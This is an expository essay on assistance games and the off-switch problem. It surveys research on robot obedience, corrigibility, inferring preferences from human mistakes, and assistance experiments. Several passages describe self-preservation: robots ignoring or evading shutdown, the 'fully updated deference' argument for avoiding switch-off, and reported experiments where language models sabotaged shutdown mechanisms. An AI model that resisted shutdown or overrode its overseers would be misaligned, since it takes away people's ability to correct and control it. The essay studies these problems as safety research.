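In the off-switch game, a robot that waits gives Harriet the final say. It could instead ask for her opinion and keep the final say for itself. The choice between these makes no difference if Harriet never makes mistakes, but Neth shows that it matters if she can.

With a range from −10 to +90 and an error rate of 2 percent, there is about an 84 percent chance that Harriet really dislikes the plan if she says no. Booking the hotel still has an expected value of about +2.8, because a hotel she likes is worth 45 on average and one she dislikes is worth −5 on average. So Robbie books the hotel whatever she says. The theorem about free information still holds, but it doesn't help Harriet.

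In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell studied a robot that keeps the final say. At each step, the human gives an order, and the robot updates its estimate of her preferences and then decides whether to obey. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise it becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only her best orders. In the long run, the worse her orders are, the more she gains from its disobedience. These results assume that the robot's models of her preferences and behaviour are correct.

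Neth accepts that a robot with good reason to doubt Harriet should overrule her, provided the robot's initial beliefs are reasonable. But suppose Robbie believes the booking's value lies between −10 and +90 when −40 to +60 would be accurate, and that Harriet errs 5 percent of the time. Robbie books without asking, which is really worth 10, whereas waiting would have been worth 16.7. The off-switch result was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify Harriet's preferences exactly. Once she can make mistakes, they have to get the robot's initial beliefs about those preferences roughly right, and Neth sees no reason to think that is easier.

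Neth also questions whether machines will always seek information. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence that could mislead it. The theorem also assumes the machine is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, but exact updating is computationally intractable in general. These gaps in the proof matter less in practice than human error, since people often give misleading signals.

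### Certain and wrong

If Robbie defers less when it is confident, and learning makes it more confident, it may eventually stop deferring altogether. Russell answers this worry with "yes and yes" (p. 200). The first yes is harmless because Robbie becomes more accurate as it becomes more certain, as long as it starts by giving Harriet's true preferences some probability, however small. In the end it does exactly what she would have done, and she never wants to switch it off.

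The second yes applies to a Robbie that ruled out Harriet's true preferences at the start. Suppose Robbie is sure that she values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents and a staple at the rest of the dollar, but she actually values a paperclip at 12 cents. In Russell's note 16, Robbie offers her four paperclips for one staple. She sensibly refuses, since she would be giving up 88 cents for 48. Robbie has to treat the refusal as a mistake. That mistake would cost her 25 cents if she valued paperclips at 25 cents, and 50 cents if she valued them at 30. Under noisy rationality the less costly mistake is more likely, so Robbie shifts towards 25.

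With β at 10 per dollar, one refusal multiplies the odds that Harriet values paperclips at 25 cents rather than 30 by about 11, and three refusals multiply them by more than 1,400. Robbie ends up certain of 25 cents and stops asking permission. But even if Harriet did value paperclips at 25 cents, she would refuse only about 8 percent of the time, so three refusals in a row should have made Robbie doubt all its hypotheses. Robbie doesn't doubt them because Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with one another.

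Russell's remedy is for Robbie never to rule anything out. Robbie should allow for the possibility that Harriet would pay to be rid of staples, perhaps because she once stapled her finger to a table. It should also allow for the possibility that its list of her concerns is incomplete. If the list for climate policy leaves out the colour of the sky, Robbie will turn the sky orange for a slightly better result on sea level and rainfall. Ideally, Robbie would infer that something was missing when the listed concerns couldn't explain Harriet's choices. Russell knew of no working machine that did this (p. 202).

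Milli and colleagues simulated a robot whose model lacked some features that the human cared about. It was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than a robot that blindly followed orders. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient and did no lasting harm. Milli and colleagues also tested a robot that obeyed the first ten orders while checking whether its model could explain them, and kept obeying if the model couldn't. This helped when features were missing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case that this check misses. If the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, the robot predicts the human's orders perfectly and then carries out the bad one.

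Robbie can also become impossible to correct when its list is complete and Harriet makes no mistakes. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot build one of two block shapes. At one stage, the first shape needs a block at the side, while the second can take one at the side or on top. Suppose the person wants the first shape and the robot gives it probability b. If she places a block at the side, a robot that assumes she is working alone raises that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational it thinks she is. When b is below 1/3, the new probability is still below one half, so the robot builds the second shape whatever she does.

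As a fix, the paper proposes a robot that assumes she is choosing her moves to teach it. The paper proves that, for a certain class of games, this lets her convey any goal in one step, whatever the robot believed at first. The proof assumes that she anticipates how a simpler robot would interpret each move. The paper argues that the proposed robot is more responsive even to people who aren't trying to teach it, but that would presumably make it more responsive to their mistakes as well.

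### Fully updated deference

The essay *Problem of fully updated deference* objects to the whole approach on the grounds that the machine can learn. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Russell's group. An uncertain machine lets people switch it off because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. But it could do better by staying on, learning what they know by observing them, and then pursuing the goal itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now.

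In the hotel example, Robbie's incentive to bypass Harriet comes entirely from her mistakes. If Robbie could work out the hotel's exact value to her from her past bookings, that would be worth 18, the same as asking a Harriet who never made mistakes. If she errs 10 percent of the time, asking is worth only 15.4, so Robbie gains 2.6 by bypassing her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had conceded in their conclusion that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their model, and that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide. Making human behaviour uninformative would not solve the problem, because a person reaching for the switch would then give the robot no information either.

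Russell partly answers this by accepting that the machine could stop deferring but arguing that this would be harmless. If Robbie's initial beliefs allow for Harriet's true preferences and it interprets her behaviour correctly, it will do what she wants once fully updated, so she loses nothing when it stops deferring. The essay accepts that a machine that would reliably learn the right goal could safely be left to act on its own. But it argues that nobody knows how to specify such a machine, and that any starting point people can now write down would probably lead it to goals far from human values. It would then resist correction much as a machine with a fixed objective would.

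That is Russell's 12-cent example on a larger scale, and he agrees it would be a problem. He is more hopeful that designers can make the initial beliefs broad enough. He says less about when a machine might start resisting, and one that expects to know better later could do so while it is still badly wrong.

### When the programmers make the mistake

Carey argues that a shutdown button has to work when the rest of the design has failed, including the robot's beliefs about what people want. In his example, a safe option is worth 1 and a risky one is worth either 2 or -50, with equal chances. Only the human knows which. There is also a 10 percent chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot value the -50 outcome at +54. The faulty robot takes the risky option whatever anyone tells it and ignores an order to shut down, because nothing it could learn would make stopping look better.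 The loss of 50 therefore occurs 5 percent of the time and lowers the average total by 2.5, which makes that total negative whatever the human does.

Hard-coding the robot to obey the shutdown order restores an expected gain of 0.9. But the faulty version of the robot will avoid the situation in which the button works if it can. Giving it a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Giving it exactly the reward it would otherwise have received stops working once avoiding the button brings even a trivial benefit.

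Russell predicts this sort of evasion (pp. 202–203). A robot told to fetch coffee without disabling its off switch might surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas. He concludes that the machine must have an incentive to defer. Carey's examples support Russell's point about loopholes, but they also show that a programming error can remove that incentive. Carey would prefer a small, separately verified shutdown module that the robot has no incentive to remove. He thinks one is feasible but doesn't supply a design.

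Some language models, which aren't built as assistance-game players, have already resisted shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which models including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, even though the system prompt is supposed to take priority over other instructions.

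Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown order absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobeying it. They show that, in theory, this makes a robot both useful and possible to shut down. They also say it would be hard for a machine to learn from preference data that a person's preference about shutdown depends on the order she has just given. Designers would presumably have to specify the priority correctly themselves.

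## Can a machine tell a person's mistakes from their preferences?

The off-switch results assume Harriet's error rate is known. In practice, Robbie would have to estimate it from the same behaviour it uses to learn her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine both. They describe a person as a reward function, which scores everything she might do by how much she values it, and a planner, which contains all her biases and limitations. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, which is all that Robbie sees.

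Suppose Harriet takes coffee rather than tea every morning. Three very different pairs fit:

| How Harriet chooses | What she values | How Robbie should help |
|---|---|---|
| She takes what she values most | Coffee | Bring coffee |
| She takes what she values least | Tea | Bring tea |
| She follows a routine, whatever she values | Neither | It makes no difference |

Watching more mornings doesn't help, because all three pairs predict coffee every time. The ambiguity remains even when Armstrong and Mindermann assume that Robbie can already predict what Harriet would do in every possible situation, because any reward function fits her behaviour if the planner is odd enough. Citing earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever Robbie does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible.

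Researchers who use the noisy rationality model avoid this problem only by assuming that β is positive. For a single choice, the formula multiplies β by Harriet's values, so the probabilities stay the same if both change sign together. Assuming a positive β rules out the possibility that Harriet prefers tea, which is sensible, but nothing she does could confirm the assumption.

### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

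When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing an explanation takes only two minus signs, one in the planner and one in the reward function, so an explanation and its reverse are about equally simple. The explanation in which Harriet has no preferences is also simple, since it needs only a program for her behaviour and a reward of zero.

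A realistic explanation has to specify more than an empty one, including the size of each bias in each situation. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner has to include the strength of that effect, which seems to be greater for chocolate than for wine. A program that only reproduces Harriet's behaviour doesn't have to separate her biases from her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect the shortest program to be one of the empty explanations.

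The paper presents this weaker part of the argument as a conjecture. It shows that a realistic explanation is complicated, but Harriet's behaviour is complicated too. If her brain pursues goals with limited means, a program that does the same might be the shortest way to reproduce what she does. Even then, the reversed explanation would be only a few symbols longer, and the difference depends on the programming language.

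### What people assume about one another

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to add what they call normative assumptions, about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about one another's wants and mistakes, which they couldn't do from observation alone. So the theorem rules out a machine that starts with only data, but it doesn't rule out one that starts with some human psychology, as Russell wants.

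Designers would still have to decide whose psychology to use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player with a very strong hand calls a confident opponent. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his manner that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Someone who could read her decision procedure could tell whether she had relied on the cards or his behaviour, but only if they knew which parts of the procedure represented each.

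Separating mistakes from preferences correctly would also have a drawback. A machine with an accurate model of what Harriet wants, and of the mistakes she makes in pursuing it, can serve her preferences better by taking decisions away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of the argument by Milli and colleagues that a robot shouldn't blindly obey an irrational person.

### Doughnuts on the way to lunch

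Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already built assumptions about human psychology into an algorithm. The people they model can have false beliefs and give in to temptation. They model temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward delayed by d is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, and a higher k means a more impatient person. If k is 1 and delays are in days, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her. But she prefers $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

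Their main example is a walk to lunch, and the numbers here are added for illustration. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 to the walker and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 24. The café is five steps away, and she passes a doughnut shop after three. Another branch of the shop is two steps away in the opposite direction. With k at 1 and delays measured in steps, the café's discounted value at the start is 4 and the nearest doughnut's is 3.3, so she sets off for the café. When she reaches the doughnut shop on her route, the doughnut's value is 10 and the café, still two steps away, has a discounted value of 8, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call this walker naive. A sophisticated walker would foresee the temptation and take a longer route around the shop.

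An observer that assumes noisy rationality has to attribute the naive walker's route to chance or to a liking for the farther shop, because someone who wanted a doughnut would have gone to the nearer branch. The algorithm of Evans and colleagues also considers temptation, and estimates her values, beliefs, impatience and randomness together. In one test, given two trips ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café, it assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. Without temptation in the model, it inferred that she preferred doughnuts and attributed the café trip to noise.

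Fifty people judged the same three trips, and 54 percent said the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is close to the algorithm's answer, but also close to chance. Another experiment gives clearer support. Evans and colleagues told 120 people that the walker knew the area and showed them her earlier trips to the café. These people rated temptation, whether she gave in to it or avoided it, as the best explanation of her route. People without that background more often guessed that she hadn't known about the nearer shop or liked the other one better.

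These experiments test whether the algorithm interprets people as other people do, but the algorithm and the people could both be wrong. Evans and colleagues want a better standard. Their algorithm also assumes that the walker's preference from a distance is her real one and that eating the doughnut is a lapse, which observation can't establish.

If the assumptions are right, mistakes can be useful evidence. A walker who felt no temptation would go to the café whenever it was worth more than 10 to her. The naive walker goes to the nearer doughnut shop if the café is worth less than 20, gives in on the way if it is worth between 20 and 30, and reaches the café only if it is worth more. The naive walker's route therefore shows which of three ranges the café's value falls in, while the other walker's route shows only which of two. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports the same effect in three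 simulated environments. For some kinds and amounts of irrationality, a robot with the correct model learned more from an irrational person than from a rational one. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022) applied hyperbolic discounting to assistance by simulating a machine that had to help people without knowing how impatient they were.

*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) models something closer to Russell's subroutines. The person in their model chooses noisily among whole courses of action, such as taking a taxi, as well as among single steps. She may take a taxi because it is a familiar way to get across town and she hasn't worked out a better one. An algorithm that treats every minute of the ride as a new choice will infer that she likes sitting in taxis. Their model can count the ride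 as one choice, which would also help with Harriet's footnotes, but someone first has to list the courses of action available to her.

### Helping someone who makes mistakes

The original solution of the assistance game required Harriet to follow her part of the joint plan perfectly. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, including Russell, relaxed this requirement in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). When Robbie evaluates a plan, it knows how it would respond to each thing Harriet might do, so it can calculate what each action is worth to her for every possible θ. A perfect Harriet would take the best action, but Malik and colleagues let her choose by any rule that turns those values into probabilities, including noisy rationality. Their method also avoids searching through all the rules she might follow. On a cooking task with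 three possible recipes, it took 0.11 seconds instead of 395.

In the cooking task, Harriet and Robbie each add an ingredient or wait, and only Harriet knows the recipe. In one solution she adds tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting makes no progress on the sandwich, but she does it because adding bread, which goes with both recipes, could mislead Robbie.

Malik and colleagues then simulated a Harriet who made noisy errors in a task with four possible recipes. When she tried to teach Robbie, they made the right dish 96 percent of the time if Robbie assumed she was perfect and 97 percent if it allowed for noise. When she acted as if she were alone, they succeeded between 36 and 48 percent of the time, depending on Robbie's model of her. Her teaching mattered much more than whether Robbie had the right model of her errors.

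Teaching also helped when they gave her a systematic bias towards waiting. But they created the bias by giving her an extra reward of 0.25 each time she waited, and a person who is rewarded for waiting prefers to wait. Twelve people, ten of them with technical backgrounds, also tried the task with a robot that expected teaching and one that didn't, and they knew which was which. The robot that expected teaching did marginally better overall (p = 0.08) and clearly better only with five recipes, though ten of the twelve people preferred it.

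The method assumes that Harriet's errors depend on the true values of her actions, so it doesn't cover misjudgements like Lee Sedol's.

### Helping someone who is still finding out

Harriet may also not know whether she likes something, such as durian, until she tries it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards she doesn't know. In each round, she requests an option, the robot provides either that option or a different one, and only she sees how good it was.

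If a person already knew her preferences and made only random errors, the robot could provide whatever she requested most often. If she is still learning what she likes, this can fail permanently. Suppose the robot is helping her arrange her desk, and the better of two layouts happens to be uncomfortable the first time. She requests the other, the robot keeps providing it because she keeps requesting it, and they never return to the better one. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can avoid this by occasionally giving her each option, even when she hasn't requested it, as long as she most often requests the one that has gone best so far.

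They also found that a worse learner can be easier to help. Suppose Harriet keeps a layout after a comfortable day and switches after an uncomfortable one. If one layout is comfortable on 80 percent of days and the other on 40 percent, she will spend a quarter of her time with the worse one, however long she continues. But a robot that knows her rule can infer from each request exactly how the previous day went, so it can do as well as the best possible learner who sees the rewards directly. If the robot assumes the wrong rule, it will misread her requests.

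### Building houses in Minecraft

These experiments used small tasks and mostly simulated people. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell also co-wrote, tests a much larger assistance game based on the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and over 20,000 actions, and each correct block earns a point while each wrong one loses one. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the goal and the person's next action, then searches ahead for a helpful move.

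To train it, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated person, and they compared eight. Some pursued the goal by reinforcement learning, including one close to noisy rationality. Others imitated recordings of five people building houses, and the rest combined imitation with planning. The best of each of the last two kinds compare with the noisily rational one as follows (a lower prediction error is better):

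| Human model | Error in predicting people's actions | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Close to noisy rationality | 12.23 | 99% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The noisily rational builder built too well and predicted people badly. The pure imitator predicted single actions well, but its small errors accumulated. Assistants trained with the two reinforcement-learning builders performed worst, which is direct evidence against the usual assumption, at least for this task.

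Laidlaw and colleagues trained their final assistant with the builder that combined imitation and planning. The assistant cut that builder's average number of actions from 245 to 179 and built about a quarter of the house. An assistant trained to copy a human helper cut the number only to 241.

Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of the two assistants, and with an expert human helper, in varying orders. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. Several were impressed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others. The study was small, but it is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant for imperfect people.

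The blueprint also made the problem raised by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem easier. The experimenters had chosen the goal, so they knew what each person was trying to build and could learn how people go wrong in building it. Outside the laboratory, nobody has a blueprint of what Harriet wants, so the approach relies on her making the same kinds of mistakes with her own goals as with goals someone else sets her.

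### Proposals people can check

Many AI systems offer a change and let the person accept or reject it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski studied people who have trouble judging what they are offered. A programmer may reject a sweeping rewrite of her code because she can't check it, even if she would like the result. In Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, the chance that she accepts is

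P(accept) = σ(κ[ΔV − ρg(d)])

Here ΔV is how much better the proposal is by her own standards, and d is how far it departs from what she has now. The function g converts that distance into how hard the proposal is to check, ρ sets how much that difficulty puts her off, and κ sets how decisive she is. Finally, σ converts the result into a probability, so that zero becomes one half.

To learn ρ, an assistant should sometimes make proposals she will probably reject. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which ΔV equals d, g(d) is d², ρ is 0.5 and κ is 1. Her chance of accepting peaks at about 62 percent, at a distance of 1. At a distance of 3 it is only 18 percent, but her answer carries about fifty times as much information about ρ, by a standard statistical measure. Very small changes reveal little because anyone can check them, and very large ones reveal little because she is almost certain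 to reject them.

Their planner considers how each possible answer would affect its next proposal. In simulations without human participants, it did better than planners that ignored the difficulty of checking or looked only one step ahead, provided that checking was the main obstacle. The model assumes that difficulty always makes people more likely to reject a proposal, so it leaves out cases such as a programmer who approves a large change because reading it would take too much effort.

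### Preferences that change between rounds

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell also co-authored, proves how well Harriet and an assistant can learn to work together over many rounds. Harriet's preference can change from round to round. She sees it and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both learn how much reward they earned.

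Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' algorithms guarantee about 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved, minus a shortfall. The total shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so the average shortfall per round halves when the number of rounds increases sixteenfold. If the two agents agree on a code beforehand, a fourfold increase halves it. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in general, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

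The guarantee allows Harriet's preferences to change but assumes she makes no mistakes. She has to follow a prescribed algorithm, which recalculates a plan for both players from all her past preferences. The changes in her preferences also have to be fixed before the game starts. This excludes cases like Bob's, in which a machine led him to believe in conspiracy theories. The paper proves that there are fundamental limits to learning when preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

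### One model of everyone?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone should attempt this on the scale Russell has in mind. In his review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, he takes Russell to want every automated decision to draw on one constantly updated model of all human preferences, inferred from everything people have ever done. Engineers normally give each part of a system a simple objective; a satnav, for example, minimises travel time. Hanson sums up Russell's alternative as "Modularity be damned". He thinks advanced AI might instead consist of many small services, none with a very wide scope, as the engineer Eric Drexler has suggested. He would rather wait for concrete designs before deciding how to make them safe, and compares Russell's warning to a warning about nuclear weapons issued in 1500.

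Assistance games don't require a model that large. Robbie needed only three ranges of value to choose between paperclips and staples, and the Minecraft assistant modelled one person's plans for one house. Russell also says, in a passage Hanson quotes, that fixed objectives worked well while machines had a limited scope of action, and on that view a satnav can keep its simple objective.

But Russell expects machines whose actions affect almost everything, and his example of the orange sky shows why such a machine would need to know about a very wide range of human concerns. Dividing the work among narrow services would reduce what each had to know, as long as together they didn't affect something none of them was designed to consider.
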